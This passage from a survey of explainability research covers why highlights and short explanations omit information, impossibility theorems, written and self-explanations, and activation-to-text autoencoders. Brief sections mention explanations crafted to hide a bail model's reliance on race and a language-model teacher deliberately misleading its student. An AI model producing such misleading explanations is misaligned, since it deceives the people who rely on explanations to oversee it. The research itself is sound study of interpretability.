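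A model's weights count as a trivial explanation because they help machine students far more than they help people. Attention highlights removed about a third of a machine student's errors but had no detectable effect on crowdworkers. On this evidence, the highlights have the same fault as the weights, to a lesser degree, even though anyone can read them. Training an explainer on a machine student's progress could make the fault worse, because that training doesn't reward explanations for being useful to people.

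A rule that allows only highlights of the input may also exclude explanations that would serve people better. In Arora and colleagues' study, a short, readable list of influential words was the only aid that clearly improved what people could do with the BERT classifier after the explanations were removed. The rule would exclude this list because most of its words don't appear in any given review.

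## What a highlight cannot express

Even a highlight that marks exactly the right words leaves out much of what led from the text to the label.

### What the marks leave out

In the sentence "The plot is fine but the film is poorly acted", the words "fine", "poorly" and "acted" are highlighted. Their scores were 0.20, 0.30 and 0.17, but the highlight turns all three into 1. The reader can't see that "poorly" mattered most, or that "but", at 0.15, was almost highlighted. The highlight also doesn't show which way each word counted. Readers who know English will guess that "fine" counted for the film and "poorly" against it, but a highlighted "Iran" could have counted either way.

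A highlight loses more information when words act together. *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) describes an invented model that gives a review 0.9 if it contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. For "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good", the model returns 0.9 because of "very good". But the Shapley scores are 0.417 for "good", 0.367 for "nice" and only 0.116 for "very". Shapley scores average over versions of the review with words missing, and when "very" or "good" is missing, "nice" determines the model's output if it is present. A highlight of the two highest-scoring words would mark "good" and "nice", but the model would return 0.7 for those two words alone.

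Effects can also cancel out. Another of Camburu and colleagues' models adds up its ratings of a beer's appearance, smell and taste. In "The beer has an amazing appearance, a good smell, a bad taste", the ratings for smell and taste cancel exactly. Although the model gives every aspect the same weight, the Shapley score of the word "smell" is five times that of "taste". No choice of highlighted words could show the reader that two of the three ratings cancelled.

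Sometimes the reason for a decision is that something is missing from the text. If an admissions committee rejects every candidate without a research letter, a file rejected for that reason contains no passage to highlight as the cause. A highlighting method may mark something anyway. Mihaila's network, for example, always highlights at least one token, on the assumption that every prediction has some supporting evidence in the text.

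A highlight also cannot show the background knowledge a model uses. Suppose a model has to check the claim that a film came out before the Second World War, and the text gives its release date as 1937. A highlight can mark "1937" but not 1939, the year the war began, which is not in the text and must come from the model's training. Highlights cannot show intermediate steps either. To decide whether a film is longer than two hours, a model may take "135 minutes" from the text, convert two hours to 120 minutes and compare the two numbers, but a highlight can mark only "135 minutes".

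Finally, a highlight concerns a single input. If it marks "poorly acted" in one review, the classifier may respond to any complaint about acting, to the word "poorly" wherever it appears, or only to this exact phrase. Someone who wants to predict the classifier's next decision needs to know which of these is true.

### Two models with the same highlight

Two invented sentiment models work differently but can produce the same highlight. Both give a text a score and label it positive above zero and negative below zero. A highlight marks every word whose deletion changes the score. The reversing model gives "bad" a score of −2 but reverses the sign when "not" comes before it. The adding model gives +1 to "not" and +1 to "bad", perhaps because it learned from a site where people mostly wrote "bad" in the phrase "not bad". Neither model responds to the other words in the table.

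| | Reversing model | Adding model |
|---|---|---|
| Score for "The acting is not bad" | +2 | +2 |
| Change when "not" is deleted | −4 | −1 |
| Change when "bad" is deleted | −2 | −1 |
| Highlighted words | not, bad | not, bad |
| Score for "The acting is bad" | −2 | +1 |
| Label for "The acting is bad" | negative | positive |

The models produce the same label and highlight here, but they give different results when "bad" appears by itself. A reader will probably assume the reversing model without noticing the alternative, because English works that way. If the classifier is the adding model, the highlight will have seemed to confirm that mistaken assumption.

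The sizes of the changes would have told these two models apart, but full scores don't always help. A third model could give +2 to the phrase "not bad" and nothing to either word alone. Its Shapley scores are 1 for "not" and 1 for "bad", exactly the same as the adding model's, yet it is neutral about "The acting is bad". (For the reversing model, the Shapley scores are 2 for "not" and 0 for "bad", because "bad" lowers the score when it is alone and raises it equally after "not". A highlight based on them might therefore mark only "not".)

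So a highlight fits a whole class of models. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) make this precise in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They start with all the models the reader considers possible, keep those that give the observed output on the input, and then keep only those that would also have produced the same explanation. The explanation contributes the information that rules out the models removed in this last step.

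We can count these sets in the example. If the reader knows that only "not" and "bad" matter, and that "not", "bad" and "not bad" each have a whole-number score from −2 to 2, there are 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 possible models. A positive label for "The acting is not bad" leaves 50 of them, since the phrase must score 1 or 2. The highlight on both words rules out models in which either word alone has the same score as the phrase, which leaves 32. A negative label for "The acting is bad" then leaves 16 and eliminates the adding model.

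Highlighting "bad" in the second sentence would rule out no more models, because the negative label already implies that the word matters. The two labels alone would have left 20 models. The reader has ruled out 109 models and needed a highlight for only four of them.

More examples shrink the class only if they distinguish between models still in it. A thousand reviews that contain "bad" only in the phrase "not bad" would not distinguish the reversing model from the adding one. A real classifier responds to thousands of words and their combinations, so the class starts with far more than 125 models.

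### Losses in two experiments

Pruthi and colleagues measured how much two of these omissions hurt a machine student's performance. Leaving out the first, the size of each effect, made little difference. The full list of attention scores could carry about 70 times as many bits as a 10% highlight, but its advantage was under a point with 500 examples and almost nothing with 2,000. Attention scores are never negative, and each belongs to a single token, so the full list also left out the direction of each effect and how tokens act in combination. The experiment doesn't show what that information would have added.

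The second experiment comes closer to testing combination. The task was to answer a question from a passage. People wrote the explanations, which linked phrases in the question to phrases in the passage that refer to the same thing. For the question "who plays mabel's voice on gravity falls", the explanation links "mabel" to "Mabel Pines" and "gravity falls" to "Gravity Falls". To turn the links into a highlight, Pruthi and colleagues marked every token in any link and discarded the pairings. The table shows the F1 scores of the students' answers.

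| Explanations | 500 examples | 1,500 examples | 2,500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9 | 43.7 | 49.0 |
| Highlight | 31.2 | 47.2 | 52.6 |
| Links | 37.3 | 49.6 | 54.0 |

With 500 examples, the links improved the student's score by 8.4 points and the highlight improved it by 2.3, so flattening the links into a highlight removed almost three quarters of the benefit. With 2,500 examples, flattening removed a little over a quarter.

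Some of the difference may come from the training procedure. Students with highlights learned to attend to the marked tokens in general, while students with links learned to attend from each question phrase to its partner in the passage. The second procedure might work better for reasons that have little to do with the extra information.

The ranking was the same when the teacher was a model that answered questions and produced its own links. With 4,000 examples, students scored 52.6 without explanations, 54.4 with highlights and 55.5 with links. By 16,000 examples, the links no longer helped.

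In both experiments, the loss from using the simpler format shrank as the number of examples rose, presumably because the teacher's answers gradually supplied what the format had left out. If people learn at all like these students, those who study only a few dozen examples will lose the most.

### An impossibility theorem for importance scores

For some questions about a model, using even the full list of scores may be no better than guessing. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves this for a group of attribution methods that includes integrated gradients and SHAP.

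Suppose a user has the scores for one input and wants to know whether a small increase in one feature would raise or lower the model's output. A test is any rule that turns the scores into an answer, and it may involve chance. Let p_up be the probability that the test answers correctly when the output would rise, taking the worst case over all such models. Let p_down be the same for models whose output would fall. Someone who ignores the scores and answers "rise" 70% of the time has p_up = 0.7 and p_down = 0.3. The theorem states that for every test

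p_up + p_down ≤ 1

so in the worst case no way of reading the scores beats a biased coin.

The theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores for an input add up to the model's output on that input minus the model's average output on a set of reference inputs. It is linear if its scores for a sum of models equal the sum of its scores for each model. The theorem also requires the class of possible models to be moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy.

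Models with a single feature, t, are enough to show the idea of the proof. Let t run from 0 to 1, with reference inputs spread evenly over that range and the input to be explained at t = 0.5. Completeness requires the score to equal the output at 0.5 minus the average output over the reference inputs. The score is therefore 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 both for f(t) = t, which rises at the input, and for f(t) = 1 − t, which falls. A test that answers "rise" with probability q given a score of 0 is right about the first model with probability q and about the second with probability 1 − q. These probabilities add up to 1, so the test's worst-case accuracies on rising and falling models can't add up to more than 1.

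At t = 0.8, the same two models can be distinguished by their scores, which are 0.3 and −0.3. But because the class is rich, it also contains a curved function that falls at 0.8 and still has an output there 0.3 above its average, which gives it the same score as the rising line. The general proof constructs such functions by fixing the output at the input, setting the behaviour in question close by, and bending the function further away until the average is right again. Linearity allows models with many features to be built from one-feature functions like these.

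The result also applies to top-k highlights derived from such scores. Two models with identical scores have identical highlights, so the theorem already covers any test based on the highlight. The theorem assumes continuous features, but Bilodeau and colleagues remark that it extends to sufficiently rich discrete inputs.

It does not cover LIME, plain gradients or SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the input. It also does not cover the attention highlights that helped students most, because attention weights add up to 1 regardless of the model's output and so aren't complete.

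The theorem also concerns the worst case. It rules out a guarantee that holds for every model in the class, but scores may still be informative about the classifiers that people train. In Pruthi and colleagues' experiment, integrated gradients raised a BERT student's accuracy by a point. This is consistent with the theorem because the student combined 2,000 highlights from one ordinary classifier.

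Günther and colleagues have a related result that does cover gradients. They call an explanation informative if the set of models consistent with both the output and the explanation is less complex than the set consistent with the output alone. They measure a set's complexity by how well its functions can fit random labels. If the reader knows only that the model is some differentiable function with bounded outputs, a gradient at one input is not informative. It rules out many functions, but for each of them there is another that has the right gradient and differs only in a tiny neighbourhood of the input. SHAP scores are likewise uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth.

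Removing part of an explanation cannot reduce the number of models consistent with it. So if a gradient or set of SHAP scores is uninformative, a highlight computed from it is too, at least for the tabular data that Günther and colleagues study.

They also show that gradients become informative if the reader knows that the model's slopes are limited and change slowly, and that SHAP scores do if the trees have limited depth. Another option they give is a guarantee that the explanation changes only slowly within some distance of the input. In each case, the reader needs information about the model's behaviour on other inputs, which a highlight cannot express.

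Highlights also depend on a ranking, which can be arbitrary. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that when two features are collinear, meaning one can be predicted from the other, deciding which ranks higher amounts to a coin flip. They checked their results with the proof assistant Lean. Words that nearly always appear together, such as the two halves of a stock phrase, come close to this condition. If the cut-off falls between them, the highlight will mark one and omit the other for no good reason. Caraker and colleagues propose averaging SHAP scores over an ensemble of models to address this.

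Bilodeau and colleagues point out that running the model several times can answer a specific question better than a complicated attribution method. Running the classifier on "The acting is bad" immediately shows whether it is the reversing model or the adding one. But that requires access to the model, which a highlight is supposed to make unnecessary.

### Marking how words combine

Some of the missing information can go back into the marks. For two words, a simple measure of how they combine is

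interaction = score(both) − score(first only) − score(second only) + score(neither)

For "not bad", the interaction is 2 − 0 + 2 + 0 = 4 in the reversing model and 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 in the adding model. An explanation that draws a line between interacting words would therefore connect "not" and "bad" for the reversing model but not for the adding model. It would also connect them for the model that responds only to the whole phrase, whose interaction is 2, so readers would need the numbers to tell that model from the reversing one.

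Sun illustrates explanations of this kind with a model that checks a claim against a piece of evidence. The claim is that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. An ordinary highlight might mark "Rodney", "California" and "USA". A token interaction explanation could link "USA" in one text to "California" in the other, but such pairs may make little sense to a reader. A span interaction explanation links longer phrases, such as "the most populous county in the USA" and "Los Angeles County". One way to find these spans is to treat the tokens as a network, with stronger connections between tokens that interact more, and look for clusters.

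In Sun's comparison of the three types, span interactions did best on most properties. But their comprehensiveness (how much the model's confidence falls without the marked text) traded off against their agreement with human annotations, so the links that most affect the model's confidence aren't always the ones people would draw.

Another approach is to mark groups of words and give each group its own score. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) studies networks whose output is a weighted sum of such scores, so the explanation is part of the calculation. The paper proves that if each score depends on a single feature, the network can't avoid errors even on simple functions that multiply features together. In the paper's calculations, the smallest possible total error grew exponentially with the number of features.

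The reversing model shows where the error comes from. Suppose we give "not" a score of a and "bad" a score of b, and add them when both appear. The true scores are 0 for "not" alone, −2 for "bad" alone and 2 for "not bad", so the total error is

|0 − a| + |−2 − b| + |2 − a − b|

and it is at least 4 for any choice of a and b. The two single-word scores that are right on their own, 0 and −2, predict −2 for the phrase. If we add a group that contains both words and give it a score of 4, all three predictions are exact. You and colleagues prove that this works in general for functions that are sums of products, with at most one group for each term.

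You et al. also tested how much a model's performance drops when it has to rely on one highlight. On a reading comprehension task, BERT made errors on 31.8% of the examples when it read the full text and 47.5% when it read only the 20% of tokens that LIME scored highest. Some of this increase may be due to the unnatural input, but a single group of tokens also leaves out evidence that the model would have combined with the highlighted words. They therefore use up to 20 groups, each containing 20% of the tokens.

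The amount a reader has to take in rises quickly. In a 200-token text, 20 groups of 40 tokens would contain 800 marks, so every token would be marked four times on average. To avoid overloading people, You and colleagues train the network to give most of its weight to a small number of groups. Links have the same problem. A 200-token text has 19,900 pairs of tokens and about 200 million pairs of spans, so any readable explanation has to leave out nearly all of them. Someone has to set another cut-off, and interactions too weak to reach it are left out, just as the word "but" was.

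Readers also have to learn what the new marks mean. People already misjudge coloured words when colour is the only thing they have to interpret, and a line between two words could mean that one reverses the other, that they reinforce each other or that either would have been enough. Camburu and colleagues suggest combining Shapley scores with a minimal sufficient subset, a smallest set of words that produces the same output. In "The movie was good, it was actually nice", "nice" scores 0.4 and "good" scores 0.3, while the minimal subset contains only "nice". A careful reader can infer from the combination that "nice" was enough this time and that "good" would have mattered without it. But some texts have several such subsets, and Camburu and colleagues leave it to future user studies to measure how much the combination helps people.

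Links and groups still use only words from the input. They can connect "1937" to "before the Second World War", but a reader who doesn't know when the war began would need the explanation to state the date.

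## How much any short explanation must leave out

Some of what a highlight omits could be restored with little added length. For example, giving each of 20 marked tokens a plus or minus sign adds 20 bits to the roughly 90 that the highlight can already carry. Other losses may be unavoidable in any explanation short enough to read. To tell the two kinds of loss apart, we need a measure of how short a description can be in any format.

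### The length of the shortest program

Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces something. The string "01" repeated a million times has two million characters, but a program of about 20 characters can print it:

print("01" * 1000000)

A program that prints a record of two million coin flips almost certainly has to be about as long as the record itself, because there are far fewer short programs than possible records. Of all the strings of zeros and ones of a given length, fewer than one in a thousand can be printed by a program more than 10 bits shorter than the string.

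The complexity of a model f, written K(f), is the length in bits of the shortest program that gives the same output as f for every input. Changing the programming language changes K(f) by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one language into the other.

For the BERT-base classifier, K(f) is at most about 440 megabytes, because a program could contain the weights and brief instructions for running them. It might be far less. If faulty training had made the network label every review positive, a one-line program could replace all 110 million weights.

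### Why a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, defines an explanation of a model f as a function g that approximates f and that people can interpret. It takes the same inputs as f and gives outputs of the same kind. Rao uses low complexity as the measure of interpretability, so the best explanation of complexity k or less has the error

ε_f(k) = the smallest E(f, g) among all g with K(g) ≤ k

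E can be the average disagreement over the inputs that occur in practice, or the worst disagreement on any input. For a classifier, we can count each disagreement as 1 and each match as 0. The average error is then one minus the simulation accuracy, so 1 − ε_f(k) is the highest simulation accuracy any student can reach with a predictor of complexity k or less.

Rao's complexity gap theorem states that if g is simpler than f, the two must differ on at least one input. The proof takes three steps:

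1. Suppose that g gives the same output as f on every input.
2. Then f and g are the same function, and the shortest program for g also computes f.
3. So K(f) is no greater than K(g), which contradicts the assumption that g is simpler.

Rao requires g to be simpler by some constant margin, but the proof doesn't need one. The theorem follows almost directly from the definition of complexity, and the idea is older. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) says that "explanations must be wrong", since a model with a perfectly faithful explanation would itself be interpretable.

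The theorem guarantees only that the explanation is wrong on at least one input, and that input may not matter. Suppose a classifier follows a simple rule except on one particular sequence of 200 random tokens, which gets the opposite label. Recording that exception takes about 3,000 bits, at 15 bits per token. An explanation that omits it is 3,000 bits shorter and fails only on a text nobody will write. But 3,000 bits could instead record 187 words and whether each counts for or against a film, and omitting those might change the labels of many real reviews. The number of bits an explanation leaves out is a poor guide to how often it will be wrong.

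This weakens one of Rao's conclusions, that no regulation can secure unrestricted capabilities, interpretable explanations and negligible error at once. Rao argues that the error stops being negligible as the gap in complexity grows. But the average error can stay negligible, because making a random exception longer widens the gap without limit and still affects only one text.

*The Explainability Trilemma*, a commentary on Rao's paper, gives a more realistic case. A model that classifies retinal scans may respond to combinations of measurements that no eye can produce. A simple explanation could be right about every real scan even if it were wrong about those combinations. But a new group of patients, a new sensor or a deliberate attack could introduce inputs on which the explanation fails.

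### Explanations that only have to hold nearby

A local explanation has to match the model only in a neighbourhood of one input. For a given complexity, the best local explanation matches the model there at least as well as the best global one, because the global explanation also applies in that neighbourhood. A local explanation can also be much shorter than a global one.

Rao shows this for models whose output changes by at most L for each unit of distance between inputs. Suppose L is 2, each feature runs from 0 to 1, and we can tolerate an error of 0.1. One way to explain the whole model is to divide the input space into small cells and list one output for each. This takes 10 cells with one feature, 160,000 with four, and about 20 trillion with nine, though a particular model may have a much shorter explanation. But a single number is enough to explain the model within a distance of 0.05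 from any input, however many features there are, because the output can't change by more than 0.1 over that distance.

Rao's proof that local explanations stay short works only for neighbourhoods that need a single value. Rao claims that they stay short in larger neighbourhoods too, because a small program can work out which cell an input falls in and return the right value, but the program would have to store all the values it might return.

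Inputs that occur in practice may also fill only a small part of the input space. Rao gives the example of data that have 1,000 features but lie close to a 10-dimensional surface. The length of the list then grows with the 10th power of the accuracy we want, rather than the 1,000th.

Local explanations fail when readers apply them to inputs too different from the one explained. The reversing model from the previous section gives "The acting is not bad" a score of +2. Removing "not" lowers the score by 4, and removing "bad" lowers it by 2. An explanation that subtracts these amounts is exact when at most one of the two words is missing. When both are missing, it predicts 2 − 4 − 2 = −4, but the model gives 0.

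*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) proves that if a class of functions is too simple to match the model everywhere, any local explanation from that class will be wrong somewhere, however accurate it is around its own input. Each function in the class has a largest error over the input space. If d is the smallest of these largest errors, the explanation has an error of at least d in some other neighbourhood. The proof finds the input where the explanation does worst and extends the neighbourhood to include it.

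### Four conditions that cannot all hold

The gap theorem compares an explanation with a model. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, bring in the task as well. They prove that four conditions can't all hold:

- The environment is complex, which means that the right outputs are hard to specify even for someone who has the inputs.
- The model performs well.
- People can interpret the explanation.
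- The explanation is completely faithful, so that a fixed program can use it to calculate the probability of every possible output to any precision.

A serial number would identify a model uniquely, but it would fail the last condition because nobody could calculate anything from it.

Interpretability is hard to define, so Suzuki and Wang use length instead. An explanation that is too long can't be interpretable, because people can read and remember only so much. A person reading 238 words a minute, day and night, would get through about 4 billion bits of text in a year. A model with seven billion weights, which is small by 2026 standards, takes up 28 billion bits even at 4 bits per weight. BERT-base, at 3.5 billion bits, would take 10 or 11 months to read. Remembering it would be even harder, since the record for memorising digits of pi is 70,000, or about 233,000 bits.

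A long text can be easy to understand if it is regular, such as "01" repeated a million times. Any text that regular also has a short equivalent, so if no short explanation exists, no long and regular one exists either.

For a single input x and output y, the inequality is

−log₂ Q(y|x) + ℓ + 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

Q(y|x) is the probability the model gives to y, and ℓ is the length in bits of a completely faithful explanation of the model's behaviour on x. C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y given x. The constant c, which is negative in the proof, is the same for every model, input and output. The first term is a penalty for poor predictions, which is zero when the model is certain of y and grows as y becomes less likely. In words, the penalty plus the length of the explanation can't be much smaller than the complexity of the output.

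The proof treats the explanation as part of a compressed message. To send y to someone who already has x, you first send the explanation, which the receiver uses to calculate the probability of each possible output. A standard coding method gives likely outputs short codes, so you can then identify y with about −log₂ Q(y|x) more bits. The explanation and the code together form a program that produces y from x, so their combined length is at least that of the shortest such program. The remaining logarithm accounts for the bits that mark where the explanation ends.

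Suppose the shortest program for an answer has 10,000 bits and the model gives that answer a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰. Ignoring the constant, the explanation needs about 8,000 bits, or 1,140 characters. The same inequality holds on average over all the inputs and outputs in the environment. It also applies to an explanation of the whole model, because that would explain the model's behaviour on each input.

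A complex output doesn't always require a long explanation. If a model recites a particular telephone directory perfectly, its penalty is zero, and a completely faithful explanation has to contain about as much information as the directory. A model that has to imitate 1,000 tosses of a fair coin can do no better than give every sequence a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Its penalty is already 1,000 bits, so the explanation can be as short as "it tosses a fair coin".

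The impossibility result therefore applies to language models only if language, like the directory, has a great deal of structure that no short program captures. Suzuki and Wang think it does, because programs wrote poor text until very large models arrived, but they call this a hypothesis.

### Testing the bounds

For the film-review classifier, the inequality is almost trivial. A tiny program can print "positive" or "negative", so C(y|x) never exceeds a small constant. A completely faithful explanation of one review's classification is also easy to write, because it only has to state the probabilities of the two labels. Such an explanation is pure label leakage. Suzuki and Wang offer a stricter option, which is to count the model's internal numbers as part of its output, so that the explanation must account for them too.

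Even for models with long outputs, neither paper's results yield a minimum length for the explanation of a particular model, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. If a program could calculate it, a slightly longer program could search for the first string with a complexity of more than a million bits and print it. But that longer program would still be much shorter than a million bits, so the string couldn't be that complex. Compressing a model's weights can give an upper bound on K(f), but we would need a lower bound to apply the gap theorem to a given explanation.

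Short descriptions can also be useless to people. If a network learned chess only by playing against itself, its weights are determined by the rules of chess, the training code and the random numbers used in training. If a short program generates those random numbers, the rules, code and program together may be far shorter than the weights. They describe the network completely, but nobody could predict its next move from them without repeating the training. So Rao's claim that Kolmogorov complexity corresponds to the minimal cognitive resources needed to understand a function can't be right in general, and the bounds don't explain why such a network is hard to understand.

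Suzuki and Wang treat shortness as necessary for interpretability but not sufficient. They leave limits on computing time to future work. Participants in Slack and colleagues' study could barely run networks with three hidden units by hand, even though those networks have very short descriptions.

The constant c creates a different difficulty, because it depends on the length of the program that interprets the explanation. A program that only has to read formulas can be short, but human readers bring much more knowledge. The explanation "It judges reviews as a newspaper critic would, but marks down films set in Iran" can be short because the reader already knows what critics are like. A program would need a detailed model of a critic to interpret it. A longer interpreter weakens the bound in the proof, and with one this long the inequality might not limit the explanation.

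### Applying the results to highlights

Rao's theorem is about functions, and a highlight isn't a function, because marking "poorly acted" in one review doesn't give an output for the next. But a student who learns from highlights forms a rule for predicting labels, and that rule is a function. If the rule is simpler than the teacher, it must be wrong about some input, whatever explanations the student received.

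Some highlights are also derived from functions. A highlight based on LIME keeps only the positions of the largest coefficients in LIME's simple model, and the gap theorem already applies to that model.

We can also count how many models a highlight leaves possible, as in the example with 125 sentiment models. A 90-bit message can divide the candidates into at most 2⁹⁰ groups. If a reader starts with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, at least one message leaves 2⁹¹⁰ or more candidates, which may disagree completely about other inputs. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) shows that a gradient can leave this much disagreement even if the reader knows the model is a polynomial.

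Any message much shorter than the model must leave something out, but its length doesn't determine what. The sentence "Not reverses the next word" has 26 characters, or 182 bits, about as many as two highlights can carry. It distinguishes the reversing model from the adding model and applies to every review. The highlight fails to distinguish them because of its format.

### Who decides what to leave out

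Suzuki and Wang conclude that researchers should stop aiming for complete faithfulness and instead explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the application. They also want AI governance to assume that explanations will always be incomplete. But people may disagree about which parts matter. A developer who wants good average accuracy may not care that a classifier marks down films set in Iran, while the director of such a film would care a great deal.

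Rao proposes a separate set of requirements for each purpose. Each set would specify the relevant inputs, the largest acceptable error, the permitted kinds of explanation and their maximum complexity. A regulator auditing a model and a person affected by its decision could then receive different explanations. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* similarly recommends defining the task before choosing a method. *The Explainability Trilemma* asks organisations to record which inputs they assume and how they will notice when those change.

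Even with such requirements, whoever writes the explanation can mislead by leaving things out. *How do I fool you?* (2019) shows that an explanation can match a model's predictions perfectly while using entirely different features, because features are often correlated. Suppose a model that advises on bail relies on race, and neighbourhood exactly predicts race in the city where courts use the model. An explanation that mentions only neighbourhood would match every decision but hide the model's reliance on race. A limit on error wouldn't catch this, since the explanation makes no errors on real cases.

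*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* rejects partial explanations for decisions like bail and parole, and calls for models that are themselves interpretable. In Suzuki and Wang's terms, this keeps the explanation short and faithful but risks losing some performance. The size of the loss depends on the task and can't be determined from their inequality. The paper's main objection is that when an explanation is right 90% of the time, readers can't tell which cases are in the other 10%. Such an explanation may be good enough for a developer looking for common faults, but a defendant needs to know whether it is right in their own case.

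## Written explanations in place of highlights

A written explanation can supply much of what a highlight leaves out. It can state that a file has no letter from a research supervisor, that a film came out two years before the Second World War began, or that complaints about the acting always count heavily against a film.

Written explanations also allow more bad explanations than highlights do. A written explanation can simply state the answer. It can also hold more information. At 7 bits per character, a 1,000-character explanation can hold 7,000 bits, almost 80 times as many as a 10% highlight of a 200-token review. BERT-base's weights would take about 500 million characters, but only a limit on length excludes them, since a file of decimal numbers is also text.

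In *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?*, Saha, Hase and Bansal (2023) had one language model explain problems to another, usually weaker one, and needed to keep the explanations from giving away the answers. The full working of a maths word problem ends in the answer, so they let the teacher send only the first step. For two other tasks, they checked up to 100 explanations by hand to confirm that none gave the answer away. The explanations still helped the student, even on later problems that came without them, when its prompt included earlier problems that the teacher had explained. But the student's goal was to solve the problems, so the gain shows that text can teach a task, which is different from teaching someone to predict the teacher. A deliberately misleading teacher could also lower the student's accuracy to chance.

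### Tokens, sentences and reasoning compared

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Pingjun Hong and Benjamin Roth used the same test for highlighted evidence and written explanations. They asked a language model a question about a Wikipedia passage and collected its answer with an explanation. Then they asked it a second question about the same passage. A judge, the language model GPT-5-mini, predicted the second answer, once without the explanation of the first answer and once with it. The test used 1,204 pairs of questions, including some questions that the passage doesn't answer.

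To make highlights comparable with prose, Hong and Roth put them into words. For a question about who patented a steam engine in 1805, they write in the token version that the most important token is "Arthur", and in the sentence version they quote the whole sentence about Arthur Woolf's patent. A third version combines the two, and in a fourth, a language model rewrites the same evidence as fluent prose. The model under study writes the last two explanations itself, one after answering and the other as step-by-step reasoning before answering.

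The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of answers that the judge predicted exactly.

| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Sentence and token | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Fluent rewrite | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Written after answering | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

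The more fluent rewrite of the evidence did much worse than the stiff template it replaced. Length doesn't explain why step-by-step reasoning came out ahead, since Llama's reasoning averaged 31 words and its after-the-fact explanations averaged 26.

The gain from sentences may have little to do with how the model works. In the paper's description of the task, the judge receives the passage, but the printed prompts contain only the two questions, the first answer and the explanation. If the experiments used those prompts, a quoted sentence gave the judge part of the passage it otherwise lacked. Random sentences raised Llama's figure by 4.5 points, which fits this reading. The top-ranked sentences raised it much more, but they may also be more likely to bear on the second question, because the dataset contains many questions written to resemble one another. The results also depended on the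 judge. With DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, sentences added only 3.9 points for Llama, while reasoning still added 17.9.

Step-by-step reasoning raises a similar doubt, which Hong and Roth tested by giving the judge one model's reasoning and asking it to predict another model's answers:

| Source of the reasoning | Predicting Llama | Predicting Mistral | Predicting Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 24.0 | 16.3 | 20.1 |
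| Mistral | 19.0 | 18.4 | 21.8 |
| Qwen | 22.8 | 17.4 | 22.3 |

Llama's reasoning added 18 points on average when the judge used it to predict the other two models. Across all three models, a model's own reasoning added 21.5 points and another model's added 19.6, about nine tenths as much. Hong and Roth conclude that most of the benefit comes from information about the task. But models that reason alike could produce the same pattern, because an accurate account of one would partly describe the others, and these scores can't distinguish between the two explanations.

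In one example, better information about the passage made the judge worse at predicting the model. The passage describes how a man called Kusala died after a banquet with Tugh Temür, supposedly poisoned by El Temür. When asked who was thought to have killed Tugh Temür, the model accepted the false premise and answered "El Temür". Without an explanation, the judge predicted this mistake. After reading the model's reasoning about the first question, which has Kusala as the victim, the judge wrongly predicted that the model would find no answer.

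Hong and Roth also trained students as Pruthi and colleagues did, with no explanations from the teacher at test time. Each student was a smaller language model that learned to write the teacher's explanation along with the answer. Highlighted tokens, sentences and the two combined changed the share of exact matches by between −1.0 and +0.2 points, so the gains that sentences had brought the judge disappeared. Llama's reasoning still added 15.3 points. Mistral's added 3.3, less than the 4.3 from its after-the-fact explanations. Learning to write out reasoning may make a student better at answering questions in general, which could account for part of even the 15.3-point gain.

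### Whether models can explain themselves

Other work is more encouraging about self-explanations, the explanations models write of their own answers. Mayne and colleagues found that these explanations made predictions about a model's behaviour more accurate for every model tested, by 3.8 to 10.8 points. For the best models, they removed about a third of the prediction errors. The conclusion also held when the researchers used reasoning traces instead of the explanations shown to users. Weak models explained themselves poorly, but above a modest level of ability, larger models weren't reliably better at it.

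A positive average doesn't show which explanations to trust. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) checks a model's explanations against its later answers. For example, a model might edit a review so that its label should flip, then label the edited review afresh to test whether it does. The results varied so much between models and datasets that the paper advises against trusting self-explanations in general. It also finds no reason to put more trust in freer explanations that such checks can't test.

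*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) questions whether existing tests suit self-explanations. A language model can give different answers and explanations for the same input on different runs, so a single run can't show whether an explanation is faithful. Asking for an explanation can also lower a model's accuracy. If it does, the explanation describes behavior slightly different from the model's normal behavior.

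### Turning activations into text

A self-explanation is just more output from the model. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start instead from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes an input. They work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. An autoencoder is a system that compresses something and then rebuilds it, and in theirs the compressed version is English text. It works like this:

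1. The target model reads a text. The researchers record its activation at one token and one layer, which gives a list of thousands of numbers.
2. A second model, the verbaliser, starts as a copy of the target. It receives a fixed prompt in which the activation takes the place of one token, and writes a few short passages about it.
3. A third model, the reconstructor, is a copy of the target cut off after the chosen layer. It reads only the verbaliser's text and tries to produce the original activation.
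4. Training compares the two activations and updates both models. The reconstructor learns to reduce the error directly. The verbaliser writes several texts for each activation and learns to favour those that lead to smaller errors.

If h is the activation and ĥ the reconstruction, the error is the squared distance between them, ‖h − ĥ‖². Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

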